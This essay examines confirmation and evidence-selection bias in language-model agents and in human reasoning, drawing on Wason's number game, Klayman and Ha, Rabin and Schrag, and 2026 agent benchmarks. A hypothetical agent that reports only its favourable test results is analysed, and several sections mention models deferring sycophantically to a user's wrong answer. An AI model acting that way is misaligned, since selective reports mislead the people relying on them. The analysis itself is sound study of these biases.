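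In my view the most revealing result is a side experiment that Jhaveri and colleagues ran to check something else.

In another experiment, three Qwen3 models in thinking mode received a list of twelve equally likely rules that fitted the starting triple, and were told that the rules were equally likely. They could run only four tests, which is enough in principle because four yes-or-no answers can distinguish up to sixteen rules. With the plain instructions, their I:C ratios were 0.55, 0.87 and 1.00, compared with 0.15, 0.19 and 0.14 in the main experiment, and they found the rule in 69 to 79% of episodes. The comparison is rough because the rules and the number of tests differed, but it suggests that the models ran few negative tests in the main experiment partly because they were not considering a rival rule.

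### Newer models and harder experiments

The models in the table date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones play such games much better. *DiG-bench* (2026) consists of 70 games in which the player must discover the rules, and Anthropic's Opus 5 beat 50 of them. *Schema* (2026) follows OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra through one level that closely resembles Wason's task. The agent has to work out which strings of the letters a, b, c and d fit a hidden rule, and it may ask about any string it likes:

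1. It asks about "a", hears "yes" and guesses that the string must end in a.
2. It tries b, c, d, ab and ba, and hears "no" each time. Since "ba" ends in a, the guess is wrong.
3. It now guesses that the string must start and end in a, and tries aa, aba and ac. All three fit, but "ac" ends in c, so this guess is wrong too.
4. It guesses that the string must have more a's than b's. It tries baa, abba and cad, and all three answers agree with the guess.

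By Jhaveri and colleagues' counting method, there were six negative tests and five positive ones, an I:C ratio of 1.2. A positive test ("ba") refuted one guess and a negative test ("ac") refuted the other. These tests come from one level of a successful run, in a system that has the model write its hypotheses as code, so they show that GPT-6 Astra can test its guesses this way, but not that it usually does.

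Finding the rules remains the hard part for such models. In the puzzle games of *Witness* (2026), Opus 5 scored 59.9 when it had to discover the rules and 97.8 when the prompt supplied them. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 63.7 to 98.6. Adding text of the same length without the rules raised scores by only about 4 or 5 points. But discovering a rule requires both thinking of it and testing it, and the scores don't separate the two.

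The comparison is cleaner in chemistry, where a researcher can fix the set of hypotheses. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026) gave ten agents the same 20 candidate mechanisms for a simulated chemical reaction. Each agent chose the starting concentrations for up to five experiments, and after each one a program reported how well every candidate fitted the data so far. The best agent, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, identified the mechanism more often than either a design that spread its experiments out or a standard optimisation method. It did worse than a program that simulated all the candidates and used approximate expected information gain to choose each experiment, but the agents did not have that program's simulation tools.

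Two language models graded the agents' written reasoning. The weaker agents often updated their beliefs correctly but were less reliable at designing experiments that would distinguish the candidates. Human chemists' ratings supported the finding about design less consistently. Even if that finding holds, a poorly designed experiment is evidence-selection bias only if the agent chose it because the result was likely to agree with the hypothesis it already favored. Kuroki and colleagues did not measure whether agents chose experiments for that reason.

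Behaviour that looks like a preference for confirmation can have another cause. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) simulated a laboratory in which an agent could make 60 noisy measurements, each of either a new protein variant or one it had already measured. On an artificial set of variants, two simple scripts used 24% and 38% of their measurements for repeats and ended with better variants than any of the five language models. Opus 4.7 used 75% for repeats, DeepSeek V3.1 91% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 94%.

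Karim and Keon then tried three aids on these three models. A running summary of past readings and a description of how the variants were related each changed the share of repeats by at most five percentage points. A list of untried variants reduced the share of repeats in all three models. On data from a real protein, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 tried an average of only 3.9 and 2.4 different variants per campaign without the list. With it, their final choices were nearly as good as those of one of the scripts. The models had kept re-testing the variants they favoured because they had run short of new candidates worth trying.

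An agent with no good alternative in mind will keep returning to its favourite even if it has no preference for agreement, which fits the experiment in which Jhaveri and colleagues listed the possible rules. Agents can also make the opposite error. Gemini 3.1 Pro spent only 14% of its measurements on repeats and often chose a winner based on one lucky reading. A repeat measurement can also show that the favourite is worse than it looked, so calling it "confirming" is a little misleading.

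### Queries, sources, stopping and reporting

Outside the laboratory an agent gathers evidence in several ways. Suppose a website is slow and an agent investigating it suspects the database. It could show evidence-selection bias at four points:

- **Choosing a test.** It times another page that relies on the database and that it expects to be slow, instead of one that doesn't use the database at all.
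- **Choosing a search query.** It searches for "slow database symptoms" instead of "causes of slow websites".
- **Choosing which source to open.** It opens the search result that blames databases and skips an equally promising one about network faults.
- **Stopping early.** It stops after one slow page because the result agrees with its suspicion, although another quick check could have changed its mind.

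In each case the bias lies in the reason for the choice. An agent that always opens the first search result on a page, regardless of what it says, is careless but doesn't favour its hypothesis.

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, recorded what ten models searched for, found, opened and answered. The models worked with small collections of invented documents, so the researchers knew which documents supported the right answer. In one experiment, the user suggested a wrong answer at the start. This made OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna less likely, by 55.5 percentage points, to get any opposing document in its search results, and lowered its accuracy by 43.5 points. GPT-5.6 Sol showed a similar pattern. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 found opposing documents about as often as they did without the suggestion and lost no accuracy.

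Haiku 4.5 and GLM-5 also found opposing documents as often as before, but their accuracy fell by 15 and 21 points respectively. The drop must have come from a step after the search, when the models decided which documents to open or how much weight to give them. Since the user supplied the wrong answer, some of these effects may be sycophancy rather than attachment to a hypothesis.

In another experiment, Xiao and Yu put a document that supported the wrong answer at the top of the results and one that supported the right answer on the same page. Opus 5 opened the document supporting the right answer in only 58 of 200 trials. It never gave the wrong answer in those 58, but it did in 43% of the rest. GPT-5.6 Sol opened that document in 193 trials and still gave the wrong answer in 69% of them. Reading more would probably have helped Opus 5, while GPT-5.6 Sol had the evidence and misjudged it.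 However, Opus 5's behaviour may not be evidence-selection bias, because a habit of relying on the top result would produce the same pattern.

It is harder to judge whether a model stopped gathering evidence too early, since every inquiry has to end. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models explore simulated rooms, most of which broke one law of ordinary physics. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash stopped after an average of 11 of its 100 turns and discovered nothing. In one room it saw a red ball start moving again by itself but continued with the tests it had planned. GPT-6 Astra saw a similar restart, put off its own plan and worked out the law. Across all the altered rooms, GPT-6 Astra made a supported discovery in 16.7% of runs, and none of the other models made any. Raising GPT-6 Astra's limit from 100 turns to 500 didn't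 help, because it stopped after about 40 either way.

Gemini 3.7 Flash stopped early in every room, whatever it had seen, which looks more like a general lack of persistence than a bias. Early stopping is evidence-selection bias if an agent stops more readily after results that support its hypothesis than after results that contradict it, even when another test is expected to be equally informative in both cases. The comparison requires equally informative tests because supporting results often make an agent more confident, and a confident agent usually has less to learn from another test.

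A card game called Eleusis gives a clear standard for when to stop. Louapre (2026), in *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?*, had language models discover a secret rule by playing cards one at a time and learning whether each was allowed. A model could announce the rule on any turn. Waiting a turn cost one point and a wrong announcement cost two. If p is the probability that the model's current rule is right, announcing it now saves a point with probability p and loses two with probability 1 − p. It is worthwhile when

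p > 2(1 − p), or p > 2/3

All the models were overconfident. When they reported 80% confidence, they were often right only about 20% of the time. Most lost more points by announcing wrong rules than by waiting too long. GPT-5.2 Pro was too cautious instead. It eventually solved 97% of its games, but it waited an average of 4.6 turns after finding the right rule before announcing it. Louapre notes that the benchmark doesn't yet analyse how the models choose their cards. It therefore measures how well they time their announcements, but not whether they prefer cards that will agree with their guess.

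Reporting only favourable results is a different fault, because it happens after the agent has gathered the evidence. Suppose that the agent investigating the website runs ten tests. Each result in favour of the database theory has a likelihood ratio of 2, and each result against it has a ratio of 1/2. Three are in favour and seven against, so together they have a ratio of

2³ × (1/2)⁷ = 1/16

Starting from even odds, the agent should end with a probability of 1/17, or about 0.06, that the database is to blame. If it reports only the three favourable tests, a reader who assumes there were no others will use a ratio of 2³ = 8 and end at 8/9, or about 0.89. This can happen even if the agent chose its tests well and weighed them correctly, and the reader did the arithmetic correctly, because the agent left the other tests out of its report. A complete record of the tests would fix the error,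 but better experiments would not.

The difference becomes less clear when an agent relies on its own notes. In a long task, an agent may keep only a written summary of its earlier steps. If the summary leaves out the seven unfavourable results, the agent will later be misled in the same way as the reader, and may choose its next tests based on that incomplete summary.

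## When testing expected successes is good practice

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that a preference for positive tests is not in itself a bias, because a positive test can also refute a hypothesis. Researchers often interpret a run of positive tests as a sign of confirmation bias. Klayman and Ha called the preference the **positive test strategy** and described it as a rule of thumb that people use when they lack information about which tests would be most useful. How well it works depends on how the hypothesis relates to the truth.

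### Five ways a guess can relate to the rule

Let H be the set of cases that fit the guess, and R the set of cases that fit the true rule. Suppose the guess in Wason's number game is "rising by two". Depending on the true rule, H and R can relate in five ways:

| How H relates to R | Example of a true rule | Positive test that refutes the guess | Negative test that refutes the guess |
|---|---|---|---|
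| H lies inside R | Rising numbers | None | 1-5-9, which fits the rule |
| H contains R | Consecutive even numbers | 1-3-5, which breaks the rule | None |
| H and R partly overlap | Three even numbers | 1-3-5, which breaks the rule | 4-6-2, which fits the rule |
| H and R share nothing | Falling numbers | Any | 6-4-2, which fits the rule |
| H and R are the same | Rising by two | None | None |

In Wason's game, any guess that fits the opening example, 2-4-6, overlaps with the rule, because 2-4-6 also fits the rule. If the guess matches the rule exactly, every result will agree with the guess, but the player could be certain of the match only after checking every possible case.

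If Wason's rule had been "consecutive even numbers" instead of "rising numbers", the guess "rising by two" would have been too broad, and a student who ran only negative tests would never have found out.

Klayman and Ha concluded that people tend to confuse two meanings of "seeking disconfirmation": testing a case that should not fit the guess, and testing the case most likely to prove the guess wrong. Philosophers of science such as Karl Popper recommended the second, while psychologists mostly counted the first. In Wason's game, the two happen to be the same.

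### Which test is more likely to refute

An inquirer usually doesn't know how H relates to R, but can still compare two probabilities:

chance that a positive test refutes the guess = P(not R | H)

chance that a negative test refutes the guess = P(R | not H)

Suppose a website has 1,000 pages, of which 100 are slow. An agent guesses that the slow pages are exactly the ones that use the database. In fact, 100 pages use the database, and only 50 of those are slow. If the agent times a random page that uses the database, it has a 50% chance of refuting its guess. If it times a random page that doesn't, the chance is about 5.6%. The guess is wrong about 50 pages in each group, but the first group has only 100 pages, while the second has 900.

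Now suppose that 500 pages are slow, but only 50 pages use the database, all of them slow. A positive test cannot refute the guess, while a negative test has a 450/950 chance of doing so, or about 47%. The agent could time all 50 database pages and still believe it had found the whole problem.

When H and R are the same size, as on the first website, the guess wrongly includes as many cases as it wrongly leaves out. It follows that

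P(not R | H) / P(R | not H) = (1 − P(H)) / P(H)

which comes to 0.9/0.1, or 9, for the first website. Positive tests are therefore more likely to refute a wrong guess whenever the guess is about the right size and covers less than half of all cases. Klayman and Ha thought that both conditions were common. People mostly try to explain things that are unusual, such as schizophrenia, which affects fewer than one person in a hundred, and they rarely put much faith in a guess that they believe predicts far too many cases or far too few.

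Even Wason's rule was not especially broad. Of the million possible triples of whole numbers from 1 to 100, 161,700 are in rising order and only 96 rise by two. His students were misled because their guesses were far too narrow. A random negative test would have refuted "rising by two" about 16% of the time, while a positive test could never have refuted it. But a student who has seen a single example has little idea how many triples the rule covers.

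These chances apply to cases picked at random. An inquirer who has some idea where the guess might fail can do better with either kind of test. For instance, among the pages that don't access the database, the agent could time those that load the largest images.

Klayman and Ha's positive test strategy also includes tests that start from a known case of the thing to be explained. If users have complained about a slow page, the agent can check whether that page uses the database. The chance that this check refutes the guess, P(not H | R), is 50/100 (50%) on the first website and 450/500 (90%) on the second. The strategy can therefore expose a guess that is too narrow if known cases are available, though Wason gave his students only one.

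Klayman and Ha describe an experiment by Ryan Tweney and colleagues that shows how positive tests can solve even Wason's problem. Instead of answering "yes" or "no", the experimenters called each triple DAX if its numbers were rising and MED if they were not. People ran even fewer negative tests than usual, but they were much more successful. They treated DAX and MED as two rules to discover and ran positive tests of each, and a positive test of a guess about MED can serve as a negative test of a guess about DAX.

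### Costs and noise

The two kinds of test reveal different mistakes, and one mistake may matter more than the other. An employer who worries mainly about hiring incompetent people should check on the people they hired, which is a positive test of the hiring rule. A doctor who screens for a dangerous infectious disease should worry more about missed cases, and so re-examine some of the people the screening cleared.

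Sometimes negative tests are impractical. To find out whether it rejects good applicants, a university would have to admit some whom it expects to fail. Most universities don't, so they find out when an admitted student is weak but learn hardly anything about the strong applicants they rejected. Klayman and Ha point out that this can make the admission rule increasingly strict. The university may have good reasons for its choice of tests and still end up with a poor rule.

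Real results are also noisy, so an unwelcome one doesn't refute a guess for certain. Even the best possible rule will sometimes get the answer wrong. Klayman and Ha measured a test by how far it should move belief on average, in either direction, and found that

expected change in belief = 2 × (z − e) × P(H is the best rule)

Here z is the chance that the test contradicts the guess, and e is the chance that it would do so even if the guess were the best possible rule. Suppose a positive test has z = 0.30 and e = 0.25, while a negative test has z = 0.12 and e = 0.02. The negative test is worth twice as much, because z − e is 0.10 rather than 0.05. So the test more likely to contradict the guess is not always the more informative one.

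### Why a fair inquirer might prefer positive tests

Klayman and Ha mostly considered one hypothesis at a time. Later work compared rival hypotheses and asked which test an ideal inquirer would choose.

Oaksford and Chater (1994) reconsidered another of Wason's puzzles in *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection*. Four cards show A, K, 2 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People have to choose which cards to turn over to find out whether every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. Only A and 7 can refute the rule, because it allows any number behind a consonant. Only 4% of people choose those two cards, while 46% choose A and 2, and 33% choose A alone.

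Oaksford and Chater scored each card by its expected information gain. They compared the rule with one rival, on which letters and numbers have nothing to do with each other, and assumed that people treat both properties in a rule as rare. Their own everyday example is whether eating tripe makes people sick. Suppose that one person in ten eats tripe, that one in ten of the others feels sick anyway, and that "tripe always makes people sick" and "tripe has no effect" are equally likely. The four possible questions are then worth:

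| Question | Matching card | Expected gain | Gain if "one in ten" becomes "half" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a tripe eater about feeling sick | A | 0.76 bits | 0.31 bits |
| Ask a sick person about eating tripe | 2 | 0.16 bits | 0.02 bits |
| Ask a healthy person about eating tripe | 7 | 0.05 bits | 0.31 bits |
| Ask someone who avoids tripe about feeling sick | K | 0 bits | 0 bits |

When tripe eating is rare, most healthy people will say they haven't eaten any, whether or not tripe is harmful. Asking a sick person is therefore more useful, even though no answer could refute the hypothesis. Ranking the four cards by usefulness gives roughly the same order as ranking them by how often people choose them.

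The assumption of rarity doesn't hold for the cards, because half of all whole numbers are even. If one letter in five is a vowel, the same calculation makes the 7 worth about 0.11 bits and the 2 about 0.02, so A and 2 aren't the best choice. Oaksford and Chater's explanation makes the habit look sensible, but it depends on people bringing an expectation of rarity from everyday life to the puzzle.

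Navarro and Perfors (2011), in *Hypothesis generation, sparse categories, and the positive test strategy*, considered someone who can think of only a few of the hypotheses that remain possible. If the hypotheses are equally likely, the best question is one to which half of them predict "yes", because either answer then eliminates half. Someone who could list them all would look for such a question and would have no reason to prefer positive tests, which check cases that fit the hypotheses one has in mind. But if the hypotheses are sparse, meaning that on average a hypothesis is true of fewer than half of all cases, too few of them predict "yes" to a random question. A positive test brings the share that predict "yes" a little closer to half.

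A positive test may be only slightly more informative than a negative one. Suppose there are 100 hypotheses that each cover a random 20% of cases, and an inquirer has thought of one. A case that fits that hypothesis will fit about 20.8 of the 100 on average, and a case that doesn't will fit about 19.8. The positive test therefore yields roughly 0.74 bits of information and the negative test roughly 0.72. The advantage grows when the inquirer has several hypotheses in mind and can find a case that fits them all.

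The simple version of this argument also depends on the hypotheses being unrelated, and they often aren't. In Wason's 2-4-6 task, the rules that come to mind ("even numbers", "rising by two", "rising numbers") overlap heavily, so 8-10-12 fits nearly all of them and a "yes" eliminates almost none. Navarro and Perfors's view that positive testing is close to the best strategy in tasks like Wason's therefore seems doubtful for 2-4-6 itself.

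Their account predicts that the preference for positive tests should weaken as the tester sees more of the possible hypotheses. When Jhaveri and colleagues gave models a list of twelve possible rules, the models ran a larger share of negative tests, which roughly fits this prediction.

Navarro and Perfors also offered a reason why hypotheses tend to be sparse. People prefer categories whose members resemble one another more than they resemble anything else. A small group, such as mother, father, daughter and son, can be unusually alike, but a large group averages over so many pairs that it is nearly always mediocre by this measure. When they scored all 32,768 groups that can be formed from 15 kinship terms, the best were small. Someone who considers only good categories will therefore have mostly sparse hypotheses.

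The strongest result in favour of positive tests covers a narrower situation. *Seeking confirmation is rational for deterministic hypotheses* (2011) proves that testing the predicted outcome is the best strategy when each hypothesis makes a single prediction about the next event in a sequence. Suppose a sequence starts 2, 4, and the next number is 6 if the rule is "add two" (probability 0.5), 8 if it is "double" (0.3) and 16 if it is "square" (0.2). If only one number can be tested, asking whether 6 comes next yields 1 bit of information on average, compared with 0.88 bits for 8 and 0.72 for 16. Asking about 6 is also most likely to refute "add two", with a probability of 0.5, compared with 0.3 for 8 and 0.2 for 16.

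The proof assumes that people predict the next event as Bayes' rule requires and that they test the hypothesis they think most probable. Four experiments supported these assumptions. In two of them, people's predictions about number sequences matched a simple Bayesian model, and in the other two, varying the hypotheses' probabilities changed which ones people tested. But the proof doesn't extend to Wason's game, where a rule such as "rising by two" allows a great many triples.

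### When the most informative question backfires

All these analyses take the hypotheses as given. An AI agent often has to invent them as it goes, and the questions it asks can affect how well it does so. Chari and Pattanaik (2026), in *Wild Guesses and Mild Guesses in Active Concept Learning*, built a learner that had to discover which numbers from 0 to 100 fitted a hidden rule. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, proposed possible rules as short programs. The learner weighted these candidate rules by Bayes' rule, discarded any that an answer contradicted, and asked the language model for more when too few were left.

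Chari and Pattanaik compared three ways of choosing the next number: the one with the highest expected information gain, a number that fitted the current favourite (a positive test) and a random number. They counted the questions that the learner needed to settle on a rule, up to a limit of 50:

| Hidden rule | Random | Positive test | Most informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd numbers | 5 | 6 | 8 |
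| Multiples of 4 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Powers of 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Square numbers | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Numbers ending in 6 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Even numbers below 30 | 17 | 31 | 17 |
| Odd multiples of 3 | 21 | 35 | 14 |
| Multiples of 3 or 7 | 13 | Not solved | 8 |
| Remainder of 5 when divided by 9 | 41 | Not solved | 31 |
| Digits that add up to less than 8 | Not solved | Not solved | 43 |

No method solved two further rules, "one less than a prime" and "twice a square minus 2".

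On the four easiest rules, the supposedly best questions did worst. Chari and Pattanaik attribute this to the fact that a very informative answer eliminates most of the programs at once, so the language model has to come up with new ones that fit an awkward set of data. Many of its proposals were invalid or too specific. When the rule was "multiples of 4", for example, the learner asked about 64 and 32, heard "yes" both times and became almost certain that the rule was "powers of 2". It didn't discover its mistake until the fifth question, about 36. The positive tester also started with "powers of 2", but it happened to ask about 1, which refuted the guess because 1 is a power of 2 but not a multiple of 4.

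Chari and Pattanaik suggest that confirmation bias may be a sensible adaptation in a mind that struggles to come up with hypotheses. Their own results give this little support, because random questions did at least as well as positive tests on every rule. The experiment does show that expected information gain can mislead a learner whose list of hypotheses is poor, because the calculation covers only those hypotheses and ignores how hard the next ones will be to find. Even this finding rests on one count for each rule and method, so the small differences may be luck.

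### Checking whether negative tests were the right choice

A count of negative tests is of little use unless we know whether those tests could have refuted the guess. *FALSIFYBENCH* checks this on every turn of a game that replaces Wason's numbers with words. A game might start with a pocketed bat, a skimmer (a bird) and a tarsier (a small primate), and the player has to find the property they share, in this case being an animal. On each of up to 20 turns, the player either names three more things to test or guesses the property. The opening examples always come from a category narrower than the answer, here vertebrates, so players tend to start with a guess that is too narrow.

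The researchers had 12 models play 100 games each. GPT-5.2-Chat found the property in 75% of its games, GPT-OSS-120B in 68% and GLM-5 in 58%. All three use extended reasoning. The best model without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1, found it in 41%. The smallest models, Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-5-Nano, also use reasoning but found it in only 21% and 12% of their games, fewer than any model without reasoning.

Positive tests made up 66 to 82% of the tests run by models without reasoning, and 27% of those run by GPT-5.2-Chat. Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between the share of positive tests and the success rate was −0.779, where −1 means exactly opposite rankings. The models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also analysed all 1,200 games while allowing for differences between models. Their fitted equation implies that a typical model would solve about 88% of games if it ran only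 negative tests and about 10% if it ran only positive ones. Each model also supplied the feedback in its own games, through separate calls, but mistakes in the feedback made little difference.

For the turn-by-turn check, GPT-5-Mini labelled how the player's guess related to the hidden property at every test. For almost every model, the guess was too narrow in more than half of the tests, so that only a negative test could refute it. The share of tests that did refute the player's guess ranged from 18.0% for Llama-4-Maverick to 59.2% for GPT-OSS-20B, and its correlation with the share of positive tests was −0.937. Negative tests were therefore mostly the right choice in these games. Jhaveri and colleagues did not track how each guess related to the hidden rule, so their I:C ratios cannot show whether the same was true in their game.

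The labels depend on the true answer, which the players didn't know. But a careful player could often have worked out that a negative test was better. If "vertebrate" is the narrowest natural category that covers the three examples, the true category can't be narrower, so the guess can only be wrong by being too narrow. Testing another vertebrate can't reveal that error, so the player needs to test something outside the category, such as an insect.

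*FALSIFYBENCH* calls negative testing the primary driver of success, but a correlation cannot establish that. Poor hypotheses could cause both positive testing and failure, since a player who cannot think of a broader category has no particular reason to test outside the current one. The hidden property "artifact", which covers things as different as churches, guitars and blankets, had the lowest success rates and also the highest shares of positive tests. Positive tests made up 50% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests in the games it lost and 20% in those it won, but its guesses were also worse in the lost games. They partly overlapped with the hidden property 27 percentage points more often, and in 92% of the lost games at least one guess was about the words themselves, such as their spelling. GPT-OSS-20B refuted its guesses more often than any other model, yet two models solved more games.

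### When a run of positive tests is biased

We can't call a run of positive tests biased without knowing what the inquirer believed at the time, including which rival hypotheses it had thought of and how likely it considered them. It would be wrong to judge the tests against the true rule, since only the researcher knows it. We also need to know what other tests were available, what resources they would have required and which kind of mistake mattered more.

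The value of a test also depends on whether its result could distinguish between the hypotheses. In some experiments that Klayman and Ha discuss, people trying to find out whether someone was an extrovert asked questions such as what the person would do to liven up a party. Introverts and extroverts answer this similarly. "Are you shy?" is also a positive test (of introversion), but it is diagnostic because the two groups tend to answer it differently. Klayman and Ha attribute the poor interviews to the choice of undiagnostic questions, not to positive testing.

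Even a run of inferior positive tests may come from a habit of positive testing and not from a wish for agreement. The two websites can separate these explanations. Suppose that on each website the agent thinks its guess and the true pattern are equally likely, and that all tests cost the same. On the website with 100 slow pages, a positive test is worth 0.31 bits and has a 75% chance of agreeing with the guess, while a negative test is worth 0.03 bits and has a 97% chance. On the website with 500 slow pages, a positive test is worth nothing and is certain to agree, while a negative test is worth 0.29 bits and has a 76% chance. Different agents would then choose as follows:

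| Agent | 100 slow pages | 500 slow pages |
|---|---|---|
| Wants information | Positive test | Negative test |
| Wants agreement | Negative test | Positive test |
| Always runs positive tests | Positive test | Positive test |

Only the agent that chooses tests to get agreement has evidence-selection bias. On the first website, this bias leads it to prefer negative tests. On the second website, it makes the same choice as an agent acting merely out of habit, and Wason's game and most turns in *FALSIFYBENCH* resemble this second case.

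## What each bias does to belief over repeated tests

A single wasted test or misjudged answer usually does little harm. Over many tests the two biases have different effects, and a version of Wason's number game shows how. An agent knows that 2-4-6 fits the hidden rule, and it considers two hypotheses:

- **A:** even numbers rising by two
- **B:** any rising numbers

The agent favours A by odds of 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80, but B is true. The feedback is right 90% of the time, whichever triple the agent asks about.

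### Slow learning and no learning

The triple 1-2-3 fits B but not A, so the answer "yes" has a probability of 0.9 if B is true and 0.1 if A is true. This is a likelihood ratio of 9 in favour of B. A fair agent's odds on A fall from 4:1 to 4:9, and its belief in A falls from 0.80 to 0.31.

An agent with evaluation bias gives the same answer less weight because the answer opposes A. Suppose it halves the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which turns 9 into its square root, 3. Its odds on A fall to 4 to 3, a probability of 0.57. After a second "yes", its odds are 4 to 9, which the fair agent reached after one.

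An agent with evidence-selection bias might ask only about triples like 8-10-12, which fit both hypotheses. Each "yes" then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.9, or 1, so the agent's belief never changes, even if it judges every answer perfectly.

| "Yes" answers so far | Belief in A: fair agent testing 1-2-3 | Belief in A: agent that halves the log weight | Belief in A: agent testing 8-10-12 |
|---|---|---|---|
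| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.005 | 0.13 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.0006 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

Discounting contrary evidence slows an agent's learning, but running only uninformative tests stops it. This holds even when some answers are wrong. About one in ten answers to the test 1-2-3 will be a false "no", which supports A by 9 to 1 and which an agent biased towards A counts in full. After nine "yes" answers and one "no", the fair agent's odds on A are about 1 to 11 million and the biased agent's are about 1 to 550, so both have correctly rejected A.

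But an agent can discount too much. On average, each answer to 1-2-3 moves its log odds towards B by

(0.9 × b − 0.1 × a) × log 9

where a and b are again the weights it gives to supporting and opposing answers. A fair agent moves by 0.8 × log 9. With a = 1 and b = 0.5 the agent moves by 0.35 × log 9, a little under half as fast. If b is less than a ninth of a, the average is negative, and the agent drifts towards A although nine answers in ten oppose it. Less reliable feedback makes this easier: if only 60% of the answers were right, any b below two-thirds of a would be enough.

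### Misreading the evidence forever

A judge can also take an unwelcome result as support, which is worse than discounting it. *First Impressions Matter* (Rabin and Schrag, 1999) models this mathematically. A person receives an endless series of signals about two hypotheses, and every signal is right with the same probability, θ. When a signal contradicts the hypothesis she currently thinks more likely, she misreads it as support with probability q. She doesn't know she does this, and otherwise follows Bayes' rule. Her errors come only from how she reads the signals, because nobody picks them to suit her.

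Suppose the agent in the number game misreads answers in this way and always asks about 1-2-3. While it favours A, one answer in ten really does support A, and the agent misreads a share q of the rest. It therefore perceives support for A with probability 0.1 + 0.9q. If this is more than one half, its belief in A tends to rise even though A is false. For any θ, this happens when

(1 − θ) + qθ > 1/2, or q > 1 − 1/(2θ)

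With 90% reliable feedback, the agent is certain to find the truth eventually if q is below 0.44. Above that threshold, it may settle on A and keep growing more confident, no matter how many answers it gets.

When q = 0.5 and A is ahead, the agent perceives 55% of answers as support for A and 45% as opposition. By a standard result about random walks, the probability that opposition ever gets one step ahead of support is 0.45/0.55, or 0.82. The remaining 18% of agents never give up A. A few others give it up but later return to it for good, so 19% settle on A in total. This share is 45% when q = 0.6 and 78% when q = 0.8.

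Rabin and Schrag expected similar results if people overlooked unwelcome signals instead of misreading them. The threshold is then exactly twice as high, because overlooking a signal leaves the odds unchanged, while misreading it moves them as far in the wrong direction as a correct reading would have moved them in the right one.

| Share of feedback that is right | A false belief can last forever if the agent misreads more than | A false belief can last forever if the agent overlooks more than |
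|---|---|---|
| 90% | 44% of unwelcome answers | 89% of unwelcome answers |
| 75% | 33% | 67% |
| 60% | 17% | 33% |

Some models may overlook unwelcome evidence this often, at least on artificial tasks. GPT-5.1 did so on DERELAB's chains of rules, but the facts in those tasks were certain, and the model may treat noisy results differently.

Weak evidence is especially dangerous in this model. If someone starts 60% sure of a false hypothesis, receives signals that are right 55.1% of the time, and misreads a third of the signals that contradict their belief, they have a 79% chance of never correcting the false belief. As signals get closer to pure noise, even a very slight tendency to misread them makes a false initial belief almost permanent. Rabin and Schrag doubted that people pay attention to such weak signals, but a program may process every one it receives.

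Misreading also makes people overconfident on average, and sometimes leads them to favour the hypothesis that is less likely given what they perceived. Suppose signals are right 75% of the time, q is 0.95, and a person thinks she has seen four signals for a hypothesis and three against. She gives the hypothesis a probability of 0.75, but an observer who knew about her bias would give it about 0.39. The three opposing signals are probably genuine, because she rarely perceives opposition that isn't there, while several of the four supporting ones are probably misreadings.

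In this example, someone so biased has only a little over a 0.5% chance of perceiving such mixed evidence. The problem is more common when milder bias is combined with noisier signals. With q = 0.5 and 50 signals that are each right 60% of the time, the person ends up favouring the less likely hypothesis about 27% of the time. Someone who has only recently changed her mind is an exception to the overconfidence. She tends to be less confident than she should be, because she probably misread some of the evidence for her new view while she still held the old one.

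In the model, q stays the same however sure the person is, and she never rereads old evidence after changing her mind. These simplifications could matter, but the model still shows that even unlimited fair evidence does not always correct a biased judge.

### What makes one-sided tests misleading

One-sided testing alone cannot have this effect. If the agent reads its answers correctly, its average posterior equals its prior whichever tests it chooses, so it cannot expect testing to raise its confidence. In the number game, asking about 8-10-12 leaves its confidence at 0.80.

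Even slightly diagnostic one-sided tests lead a reasoner who updates correctly to the truth, though slowly. Suppose the agent that suspects the database of slowing down a website again starts at odds of 4 to 1. It times only pages that have a 90% chance of being slow if it is right and an 80% chance if the cause lies elsewhere. The cause does lie elsewhere, so on average four pages out of five will be slow. Each slow page raises the odds by an eighth, and each fast page halves them. Five typical results therefore lower the odds by about a fifth, and about 31 tests bring the agent down to even odds, even though most of the results fit its suspicion.

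Something else has to go wrong before one-sided tests mislead. One possibility is that the agent counts uninformative passes as support. It might compare A with no rival in particular. It knows that 8-10-12 has a 90% chance of a "yes" if A is true, and vaguely supposes that if A is false, the chance is perhaps 30%. It then treats each pass as 3 to 1 evidence for A, although B predicts the same answer just as strongly. After ten passes its odds are

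4 × 3¹⁰ = 236,196 to 1

up from 4 to 1, and it has learned nothing. Ten passes in a row are not guaranteed, because 8-10-12 gets a false "no" one time in ten. By the same reasoning the agent would count a "no" as 7 to 1 against A. Even so, its odds on A would grow by a factor of about 2.2 per test in the long run.

Together, the two faults make the agent almost certain of a false rule. An agent that miscounted passes but asked about 1-2-3 would get "no" only one time in ten, so it would have few passes to miscount. If an agent asked about 8-10-12 but counted correctly, its belief would stay at 0.80. If the agent with both faults then began to ask about 1-2-3 and judged the answers fairly, five "yes" answers would only bring its belief back to 0.80.

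People seem to take such passes as support. Rabin and Schrag concluded from earlier psychological research that people don't fully appreciate how little they learn from "soft" questions, which would probably get the expected answer even if the hypothesis were false. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) had 557 people play a version of the number game in which OpenAI's chatbot GPT-5.1-Chat supplied the triples. The hidden rule was that all three numbers were even. Each person saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule and rated the guess from 0 to 100, then did the same after each of two more triples.

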